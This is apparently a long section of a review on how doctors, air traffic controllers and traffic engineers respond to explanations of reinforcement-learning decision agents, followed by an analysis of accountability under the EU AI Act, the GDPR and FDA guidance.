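Doctors' doses became more similar when the recommended dose was lower than what they would have given on their own, but more varied when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors followed the advice and others refused to. This happened whether the advice came from the AI or from peers. A hospital that adopted such a tool to make care more consistent might make it less consistent for some patients.

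The explanation was a list of five features, and again it concerned the patient's grouping. The program gave the highest ranks to the features in which the patient was closest to her group's average. If her blood sodium were exactly average and her blood pressure somewhat lower than average, sodium would rank above blood pressure, even if sodium had nothing to do with the recommended dose. Unsurprisingly, several doctors found the listed features physiologically implausible.

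The doctors did not find these explanations very useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, seniors rated their usefulness 1.97 on average, and the others rated it 2.22. Doctors' ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Their attitudes to AI and years of experience also barely predicted who would follow it.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. The missing correlation supports this if the purpose of an explanation is to persuade. But a doctor might find an explanation very useful because it gave her grounds to reject the advice, and another might follow good advice without needing an explanation. A better check would compare the ratings with how well doctors told good advice from bad. Researchers would need to know the quality of the advice to do this.

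### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same group provided such advice in a later experiment. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses, saw the AI's recommendation and then prescribed again.

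The researchers wrote the recommendations, but the physicians believed they came from a real system that had performed well on past records. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were unsafe because they involved extreme doses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. After each recommendation, the physicians said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out.

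| Recommendation | Decisions | Physician would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% |

This is close to a test of appropriate reliance, which the experiments with games and simulated cars lacked. The physicians allowed about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, but they also stopped about 44 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do little harm, since the physician can still prescribe a reasonable dose herself. The paper's headline figure of 92 per cent also includes physicians who did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the colleague would probably have rejected it.

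Real mistakes are likely to be harder to catch than those in the study, because the researchers chose doses so extreme that most doctors would agree they were unsafe. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped them. Physicians might well stop fewer doses that are wrong by a third. Other people can also talk a physician out of a correct objection. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe recommendation.

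Each recommendation came with four explanations. One described in words how much better the recommended treatment's Q-value was than those of other treatments. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the agent. These explanations are much closer to reasons for a treatment than a chart of the patient's grouping is.

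Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes to find out whether they used the AI's explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports usable data from 19 of the physicians. The researchers counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Physicians also did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after seeing unsafe advice.

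Physicians seem to have recognised dangerous doses from their own knowledge, without studying the AI's reasons to find out what had gone wrong. This is only weak evidence against the common hope that explanations will protect people from bad advice, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. They therefore couldn't have helped anyone notice the danger. The study also had no group that saw the advice without explanations, so the 83 per cent might have been higher or lower without them.

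Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, far higher than the doctors in the earlier experiment had rated lists of features. They rated the past cases alone 1.4. As before, the ratings did not match behaviour. Physicians who found an explanation more useful did not look at it more, and this was true of all four explanations. But gaze is an imperfect measure. A bar chart takes less time to read than a paragraph about past patients, and someone may look at a chart for a long time because it is confusing.

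### From simulated patients to real ones

None of these studies could show whether patients do better when doctors receive an agent's advice. Past records are a poor substitute for a trial, and Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse in practice. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues wrote that a prospective evaluation, which follows new patients, was under way for the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues also cite a proof-of-concept trial, published in 2023, of reinforcement learning for controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes.

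Sivaraman and colleagues describe an obstacle to trials in which doctors are free to reject an agent's advice. Doctors will not rely on the agent until a trial has shown that it works, but a trial can't show much if the doctors in it ignore the agent. Partial acceptance makes the results even harder to interpret. If a doctor gives the recommended fluids immediately and the vasopressor three hours later, recording the advice only as "accepted" or "rejected" misdescribes what the patient received.

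A trial of the agent would also need three groups to measure the value of its explanations: usual care, advice alone, and advice with explanations. The results from the 86 doctors suggest that the last two groups might differ very little, so the trial would have to be large. It would make sense to show first, in a simulator, that the explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

### Where clinicians and students differ

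The clinicians' ratings partly agree with those of the ten students who compared PolicyExplainer with text. Both groups and the three HIV researchers preferred advice or explanations with a chart to words alone. Preference for a well-made chart seems to depend little on medical training, though the charts and texts differed between studies.

Students found PolicyExplainer's charts far easier to process than long text, whereas clinicians found their cases harder with the fullest display. This is partly because the students rated the explanation and the clinicians rated the patient's case. The clinicians also had more to do. Students only had to follow the explanation of the taxi's actions, while clinicians had to compare the explanation of the agent's advice with their own reasoning and decide what to do about any conflict. One clinician said he had assumed the advice depended on the pressure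 in the patient's central veins, found no sign of this in the chart, and spent extra effort guessing what the recommendation was based on.

Extra effort can be useful when it leads a doctor to consider a treatment she had overlooked, as it sometimes did in the Explorer study. For the clinicians who never changed their decisions, it only took time and sometimes made them doubt a choice they still made.

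The students said PolicyExplainer's charts increased their trust in a taxi that drove well. Clinicians judged the AI Clinician against guidelines, physiology, the published evidence and their own habits, standards that the students did not have. One was "rapidly losing faith" in it after it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure, in that clinician's view, was not low. A student's high rating is therefore weak evidence that a doctor will act on the same kind of explanation, and even doctors' own ratings did not predict whether they would act on it.

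## Studies with operators of air traffic, power grids and roads

The AI Clinician advises on one patient at a time, every four hours. An air traffic controller may have less than ten minutes to keep two aircraft apart, and turning one away from the other can send it towards a third. The controller therefore has less time than a doctor to read an explanation, and more actions to consider together.

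Three projects describe in detail how people who do such work, or study it, respond to learned policies. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, present two prototypes from the European air traffic project TAPAS. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report an experiment from another European project, MAHALO. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MARLens*, present a visual tool for agents that control traffic lights. All of this work took place in simulators:

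| | TAPAS: flow management | TAPAS: conflict resolution | MAHALO | MARLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's decision | How long to hold each flight on the ground | Change of altitude, course or speed | New heading for one of two aircraft | Which direction gets a green light |
| Time for a person to respond | Hours, on the day before | Up to 10 minutes | A few minutes at most | None; people study recordings |
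| Questions answered | Why, why not | None directly | Part of "why" | Why, partly "when" |
| Participants | Spanish flow managers (number unreported) | Spanish controllers (number unreported) | 34 controllers | 6 researchers, 10 students |

### A day to decide

Flow managers look for sectors, or blocks of airspace, that the next day's flight plans would overload. In TAPAS, every flight is an agent. A program simulates the day in ten-minute steps, and at each step a flight can add up to ten minutes to its ground delay. A surrogate decision tree copies these choices. A second screen shows arguments for the delay a flight chose and for an alternative.

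Staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service, used the prototype for three days, the first for training. Valle and colleagues watched them work, gave them questionnaires and held debriefings. The staff considered the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They said they would not consult the step-by-step detail in daily work, but that it would probably be useful in training and certification.

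The tree also explained the delay of only a single flight, whereas the managers were responsible for sectors and wanted to know how many flights a solution affected and how much delay it saved. They could not accept only part of a solution, because a single solution might relieve several sectors at once. If a manager released one flight early, the other delays would no longer be coordinated. The managers therefore could not negotiate with the agent in the way many clinicians had with the AI Clinician.

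The managers did not think they would need many explanations even if the system acted on its own. They already rely on CASA, a Eurocontrol program that assigns delays automatically, although they cannot see how it works. This is reasonable for routine performance, which people can judge from results. But the managers were also concerned that the agent might favour some airlines or countries, and a manager could see every overload disappear for a year without noticing that one airline bore most of the delays.

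### Minutes to separate two aircraft

The second TAPAS prototype looks ten minutes ahead for aircraft that will come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. It updates its proposals for each flight every 30 seconds. The screen lists the aircraft in conflict, the time left, the closest distance they will reach and a ranked set of instructions. It does not separately explain how the agent chose those instructions.

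Controllers worked with the prototype in simulations of two sectors near Madrid. It first ran on a second screen, but the developers later moved it into the radar display. The controllers found this very useful because they prefer not to look away from the radar. They quickly understood the conflicts and proposals. Most said they had so little time that more information would not necessarily have added to what they could see from experience.

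Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system rather than explanations. The trials can't establish this for conflict resolution, because the controllers never saw a version that explained the agent's choices and had to imagine the explanations they were judging. The researchers also tested malfunctions while the system was acting on its own, and the controllers noticed every one and took over. But the controllers were well trained, and they worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills needed to take over.

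*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports an experiment from the ARTIMATION project that compared ways of explaining a program's solutions to air traffic conflicts. The program was a genetic algorithm, so it had no learned policy. The 21 participants were working, former and student controllers. They watched a conflict for 45 seconds, then had 30 to 60 seconds to study a proposed solution. The plainest display showed only the new routes and instructions. A heat map added the safe and dangerous routes that the program had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step with alternatives.

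| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Plain | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand, easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why", easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| "I understand why", hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution harder to read and did not make people feel they understood the reasons better. All 12 averages are consistent with ratings from nine people, so they may describe only part of the sample. They also measure only how well people felt they understood.

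Hurter and colleagues suggest that such displays may be more useful in training. An instructor can stop a simulation and spend ten minutes on one turn, and an investigator can spend days on a near miss. According to Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, the European aviation regulator, EASA, similarly separates explanations for developers, for users during operations, and for governance and maintenance afterwards. None of these studies tested whether explanations improve training or investigations, so the suggestion rests on what the participants and researchers expected.

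### Advice that resembles the controller's own

MAHALO tested whether air traffic controllers respond more to an explanation or to advice that matches their habits. The 34 controllers, in Italy and Sweden, first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated system that suggested a new heading for one of two aircraft. The advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, was based on the group's, or came from a reinforcement learning agent that aimed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

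Westin and colleagues also tested three versions of the display. The first showed the new heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict, and the third also stated in words how far apart the advice was meant to keep the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

After excluding two people with faulty data, the researchers found that the source of the advice significantly affected agreement in three of the four combinations of country and scenario. The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect in any of them. This is the most direct evidence that the content of advice affects acceptance more than its explanation does. But controllers did not consistently prefer imitations of themselves, as shown by how much they changed the planned distance between the aircraft in one scenario:

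| Source of advice | Average change in Italy (nautical miles) | Average change in Sweden (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solutions | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Group's solutions | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 0.54 | 2.02 |

Italian controllers changed their agent's advice least and Swedish controllers changed theirs most, but the Italian agent aimed for 6.6 nautical miles of separation in this scenario and the Swedish one for 10.7. The imitations of individual controllers were also weak, because each relied on six solutions to the same conflict and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction.

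Westin and colleagues therefore divided the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the agent's. Controllers whose distance was closer to the agent's generally responded better to its advice. There were 84 possible comparisons, across seven measures, four combinations of country and scenario, and three displays. Eleven were significant, ten of them in this direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The pattern is probably real, but the researchers found it after looking at the data.

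Controllers who preferred a different distance from the agent's tended to show less acceptance when the displays were fuller. This may mean the displays worked, because they let controllers see exactly where they disagreed with the agent. The result does not show whose choice was better, since any distance above five nautical miles is allowed, and a larger one gives more margin but usually a longer detour. The displays also stated the agent's target without explaining why the agent chose it, so the experiment provides little evidence about displays that do explain the choice.

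In an earlier and simpler test of similarity, described by Westin and colleagues, Hilburn and colleagues secretly replayed 16 controllers' own solutions to them as automated advice. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other advice, and responded to them faster. In TAPAS, however, controllers tended to accept unfamiliar solutions if these resolved the conflict. Similarity seems to help, but controllers do not require it.

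Training an agent to imitate a controller's habits also carries a risk, because the agent cannot correct those habits. Agents could instead follow standards that the whole profession shares. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Neither agent used reinforcement learning. Hawk followed rules, and Falcon calculated the best plans for several aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision.

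In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was gaining on it at 12 knots. The controllers judged the aircraft irrelevant, since the gap was closing by one nautical mile every five minutes. The display helped them find this fault, and finding it made them trust the agent less. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a safe and transparent agent if its work doesn't meet their standards.

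### When one action depends on others

Mehmeti and colleagues avoid the problem of several agents by simulating a single aircraft that flies around a no-fly zone. Their bar charts show how strongly each feature affects the highest Q-value at each step, but a feature can raise the Q-values of all three possible turns equally without affecting which one the agent picks. The no-fly zone also appears to have stayed in the same place throughout training, so the agent could not learn what effect moving it would have. A tall bar for the zone's position is therefore poor evidence that the agent uses that position to choose its turns. The team did not test the charts with air traffic controllers.

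A correct explanation can be hard to follow when it involves many aircraft. Falcon finds the aircraft that restrict a flight, then the aircraft that restrict those, and plans for all of them together, so an aircraft may turn because of another that will never come near it. Controllers valued seeing all the plans but found them a lot to interpret, and Hawk's simpler display was easier to understand.

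MARLens visualizes four agents that direct traffic on a small road network, each controlling one junction. Every ten seconds, each agent chooses whether to let north–south or east–west traffic through. The tool fits decision trees for each agent, an idea taken from PolicyExplainer. It also draws bands between agents whose features influence one another and lets users replay the traffic.

One expert studied a moment when a junction called A0 gave the green light to east–west traffic although both directions had similar queues. She noticed that one of the trees tested features of the neighbouring junction, A1, and concluded that A0 had acted to avoid holding up A1's traffic. The method does not support this conclusion, because that tree came from the critic in the agents' actor-critic algorithm. The critic receives information about all four junctions but is used only in training, while the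 actor, which chooses the light, receives only local information. The tree may help explain why training favoured such choices, but it does not describe what A0 used to make this one.

The tool was more convincing for finding faults. Another expert saw a few cars stuck at a junction. The actor's tree showed that the agent had based its decision on a different road, which was empty. The expert suggested adding waiting time to the reward function or limiting how long a light could stay the same. The existing reward penalizes the length of the queue at each step, so before discounting, one car waiting ten minutes lowers the total reward as much as ten cars waiting one minute each.

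This expert was one of six researchers who had helped define the tool's requirements. Ten traffic engineering students later tried the tool and gave it average ratings above 5.7 out of 7 on every question, but they knew the basics of reinforcement learning and had no other tool to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues included no working signal engineers, so the results do not show whether such engineers could use it.

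### Rules outside the learned policy

In safety-critical systems, engineers often use ordinary software to enforce the strictest limits. When a MARLens agent switches the green light to another direction, all the lights at the junction first stay red for three seconds so that traffic can clear. The agent did not learn this rule, so a decision tree fitted to its choices cannot explain the red light to a waiting driver.

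The division is less obvious in MAHALO, where a conventional algorithm calculates the heading and the learned agent only adjusts settings such as the distance to keep and how far ahead to look. A controller could learn from an explanation of the agent why it aims for a distance of 10.7 nautical miles, but not why the aircraft turns left.

Separate software can also change an action after the agent has chosen it. For example, an agent might propose a right turn, and a safety program might replace it with a left turn because the airspace on the right is closed. An explanation from a surrogate would then cover a turn that the aircraft never made. The screen would have to show the agent's proposal, the rule that blocked it and the final instruction.

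### Power grids, railways and live use

Grid operators also have to make linked decisions quickly. Changing the connections at one substation alters power flows elsewhere. AI4REALNET, a European project that runs until March 2027, is developing agents and screens for power grids, railways and air traffic. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes an operator's screen with a live view of the network, a history of events, warnings about risks and suggestions the operator can adopt. The project also trains programs to predict when an agent will fail. For an operator with seconds to act, a warning that the agent is likely to fail could be more useful than a reason for each suggestion, if it comes early enough and misses few failures.

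The project has published little evidence from operators. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official report on work up to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and procedures for measuring workload and trust, but gives no results from grid, railway or air traffic staff. Bessa wrote that the partners planned to bring the components together at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026, which would test the software rather than whether explanations help.

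By 4 December 2026, we had found no study of operators using visual explanations of a learned policy in live work, although a dedicated search might find one. The nearest case is GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions uses optimization rather than reinforcement learning, and it shows evidence for and against several options instead of giving a single recommendation to accept or reject.

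## Legal and ethical analysis: who is owed an answer

When a doctor accepts the dose an agent recommends and it causes harm, the patient, her family, an investigator, and perhaps a court will want an answer. Holding someone accountable means asking whether that person had control over the decision, could understand it, and can justify it afterwards. A tool that answers "why" questions mainly helps the person understand the decision.

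### Control and understanding

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) examine control and understanding in the case of the AI Clinician, the sepsis agent that doctors tried in simulations. They discuss moral accountability and set legal liability aside, because a person can have one without the other. They write that many philosophers hold a person responsible for an action only if she had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness or staying ignorant through negligence does not excuse her.

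Habli and colleagues argue that a doctor using the AI Clinician meets both conditions only in part. The system only gives advice, so she decides whether to give the dose, and she knows what the drug does. But she has handed over the interpretation of the patient's data to the agent. She can't change how it interprets the data or see exactly how it reached its recommendation. A doctor might ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the agent treats it as accurate. The agent also uses only the patient's present state, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice.

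The agent adds little if the doctor works out her own opinion in every case, but if she accepts its advice blindly, she has even less control and understanding. Safety engineers have a related problem because they now have to assess the agent and the doctor together.

The dilemma is real but slightly overstated. Half of the clinicians in the AI Clinician Explorer study did neither, and used the advice to adjust their own plans. An air traffic controller with two minutes left has less time to do that. Even for the doctor, a "why" answer explains the advice but gives her no more control over the agent. If the answer shows that the agent relied on a faulty blood result, she can reject the advice or correct the record, but she can't teach the agent to treat such results with caution.

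Explanations could also make misplaced blame more likely. Without an explanation, a doctor can fairly argue that she could not have known why the agent recommended a dose. Once the hospital installs an explanation tool, the hospital's managers or the supplier can reply that the reasons were on her screen. Blaming her would be unfair if the explanations gave no sign of the problem, as in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward.

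Habli and colleagues want assessments of moral accountability to include developers and safety engineers. They concede that these people do not fully meet the traditional conditions either. Developers choose the agent's inputs and reward, but they cannot foresee every recommendation, and engineers cannot test every clinical situation. Habli and colleagues therefore call for an updated idea of responsibility, but they do not work out how to divide the blame for a particular injury.

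A safety case is a document in which developers argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Habli and colleagues propose that developers keep revising it after hospitals start using the system, as evidence comes in about how doctors rely on the advice. The document contains information that a doctor's screen can't show, such as why the developers judged the agent ready for patients.

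### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and users

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. Its strictest rules cover systems it classes as high-risk.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the ways to comply.

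A tool such as PolicyExplainer could help a provider meet this duty, but the article does not prescribe any particular kind of explanation. The accuracy figure it requires is for the system itself, so a provider could report how well the agent performs without reporting how faithfully the decision tree copies it. The requirement that instructions be correct and clear gives a regulator some basis for objecting to this omission, but an explicit duty to report fidelity would give a stronger one. The information goes to the hospital, and the article gives the patient no right to see it.

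*Article 14* of the European Commission's text requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

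An overseer who knows about automation bias can still give in to it at the end of a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a screen carries a warning far more easily than whether the warning changes what a doctor does. The studies with clinicians suggest that checking behavior matters more, since doctors' opinions of an explanation barely predicted how they acted.

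A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, supports a proposal by a scholar named Green to rely on institutions instead of individual overseers. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review. This would shift more of the burden to people who have time to examine the evidence, but someone on duty would still have to catch a dosing error.

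According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*, deployers' own duties include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring its operation and reporting risks. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise.

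### Later dates and older systems

These three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A hospital that uses a dosing agent in October 2026 therefore has none of these duties yet.

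Many systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An agent first sold in July 2028 could still reach new hospitals in 2030 without the information that Article 13 requires. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, a deadline that may apply to systems for some public hospitals.

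It is hard to say whether this exemption still covers a reinforcement learning agent after retraining. A provider might retrain an agent on new patients without changing the screen, inputs or network architecture, and the policy could then recommend different doses for the same patient. Calling that an unchanged design would be odd, but the Omnibus refers only to a "significant change" and does not mention retraining.

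The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to products such as medical devices if the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Until then, a supplier of dosing software cannot be sure which transparency and oversight duties will apply to it directly.

### A right to explanation that misses these agents

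Articles 13, 14 and 26 mainly concern the provider and the deployer. *Article 86* in the European Commission's text gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as the deployer based that decision on the system's output.

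This sounds well suited to a patient with a disputed dose. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes point 2 of that list, critical infrastructure. Most of the agents that researchers have tried to explain therefore fall outside it:

| Agent | Where it falls | Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosing | Annex I, Section A, as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 | Does not apply |
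| Power grid or traffic lights | Annex III, point 2, if a safety component | From 2 December 2027 | Excluded |
| Self-driving car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly | Does not apply |
| Warehouse robot | Annex I, Section B, since the Omnibus | Not directly | Does not apply |
| Air traffic advice | Separate aviation law | Not directly | Does not apply |

The table is based on the assumption that the dosing software needs an outside assessment under medical device law, as software that guides treatment usually does. Annex III covers some health care systems, such as those that set the order in which emergency patients receive treatment. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation of why she waited, but not of the dose she received.

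Whether the rules cover the traffic-light agents depends on what counts as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could describe the agents in MARLens as a way to shorten queues. A regulator could answer that a faulty traffic light can kill someone. The supplier could reply that the fixed red phase, which the agents do not control, prevents collisions.

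For the last three rows, EU legislators rely on industry-specific laws. The Commission must add requirements like those of the AI Act to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and must take those requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A controller may therefore get a well-designed display through aviation law, but Article 86 gives the passengers no right to an explanation.

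Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the postponed parts include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The right under Article 86 seems to be formally in force, but a deployer could argue that no system will legally count as high-risk until December 2027.

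### When a machine decides alone

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, people's rights over automated decisions depend less on the industry than on how much of the decision a machine makes. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Both articles have applied since May 2018.

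In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

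The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, the kind of answer that "why not" tools compute, so the judgment is encouraging for designers of visual explanation tools. The GDPR's introductory text also recommends visualisation where appropriate.

The words "actually applied" call for caution with surrogate models. A surrogate tree can give a clear and concise rule, but if it tests the wrong one of two linked measurements, that rule is not the procedure the agent applied. A counterfactual is much easier to defend if someone has checked it by running the agent on the changed data. The Court did not discuss surrogates, so this is an inference from its wording.

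Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot deny access in advance in every case that involves a trade secret. A supplier therefore can't withhold an agent's workings from the authority or court just by calling them secret.

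For a patient, the main obstacle is the word "solely", because a doctor decides whether to follow a dosing agent. The earlier SCHUFA judgment weakens this objection. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A lawyer could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the agent. The argument would be harder to make about the clinicians in the Explorer study, who often ignored or adjusted the advice.

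This produces a strange incentive, because the more carefully a doctor thinks about the agent's advice, the weaker the patient's claim under Article 15 to have that advice explained. That makes sense if the doctor can explain the decision herself, but she may know little about the agent's part of the reasoning.

An agent that set doses entirely by itself would face a further restriction under the GDPR. The regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has given explicit consent, which a sedated patient in intensive care can't do, or a law allows such decisions for reasons of substantial public interest.

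AlgoSoc, a website on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act is relevant only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR's right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 should in principle fill this gap, because it also covers decisions in which people take part, but it does not do so for medical devices or critical infrastructure.

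### Independent review in the United States

In American law, whether clinicians can check software's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

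The FDA explains how it applies this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. This is much more than a "why" answer provides. PolicyExplainer's panel might supply part of the logic, but not the data or the test results.

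The 2022 guidance also treated software that supports time-critical decisions as a device, partly because a clinician in a hurry is more likely to rely on it without considering other information. The 2026 revision was more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but only where just one option is clinically appropriate. Since doctors disagree about fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, a dosing agent would have trouble meeting that condition and would probably count as a device however good its explanations were.

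The FDA would then examine the agent's safety and effectiveness instead of leaving each clinician to check them, but the agent would not be banned. This seems sensible because reviewing an explanation takes time and doctors often don't look at one for long. It does not give patients a right to an explanation, and a developer who satisfied the FDA might still not meet the European rules.

### One disputed dose

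A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A woman is in intensive care with sepsis, and an agent recommends doubling her vasopressor dose. Her doctor asks why, and the screen shows a rule from a surrogate tree: mean blood pressure below 60 and lactate, a sign of poor circulation, above 4. The doctor doubles the dose. The patient survives but loses two fingers because the drug narrowed the blood vessels that supply them. Eight months later, she asks the hospital why she received that dose.

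The "why" answer covers only a small part of what she or her lawyer might want to know:

| Question | Does the "why" answer cover it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurements led to the advice? | Yes, if the surrogate is right about this patient | The agent, run again on the recorded state |
| Were the measurements correct? | No | Medical and laboratory records |
| Which patients did the agent learn from? | No | The provider's documentation |
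| What did its reward count as success? | No | The provider's design records |
| How well did it do in tests on similar patients? | No | Test reports |
| Which version gave the advice? | No | Logs |
| Why did the doctor follow it? | No | The doctor and her notes |

The choice of reward may be the most important omission. If this agent's reward counted only survival, as the AI Clinician's did, losing fingers would not lower it, and the agent might choose a higher dose for a tiny gain in expected survival. A rule about blood pressure and lactate cannot reveal this. Reward bars could show that only survival counted, but a patient would still have to notice what the reward left out.

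The doctor also did not choose the reward. If the developers left injuries out of it, or the hospital bought the agent without asking whether the reward included them, they had control over the part of the decision that went wrong. An inquiry that examined only what the doctor saw on her screen would miss their role. She may still be at fault, for example if she ignored obvious signs of poor circulation in the patient's hand.

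If this happened in October 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 would not yet apply. If it happened in 2029 with a newly designed agent, the provider would have had to give the hospital information about the agent's accuracy and limits and, when appropriate, its training data. The hospital would have had to keep the logs and assign a competent person to oversee the agent.

The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but the patient asked after eight. Her lawyer could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for a drug that can cause permanent injury, and national rules on medical records may require longer. If neither argument succeeds, the hospital could have lawfully deleted the best evidence before she asked.

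Article 86 would not help her, because the agent is a medical device outside Annex III. Her GDPR claim to information about the agent's logic would probably fail because a doctor made the decision, unless a court extended the SCHUFA reasoning to medicine. She could still request her personal data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court treated the credit profile the company had generated as something the woman could access, so the agent's recorded recommendation is probably accessible too, though without the reasons for it.

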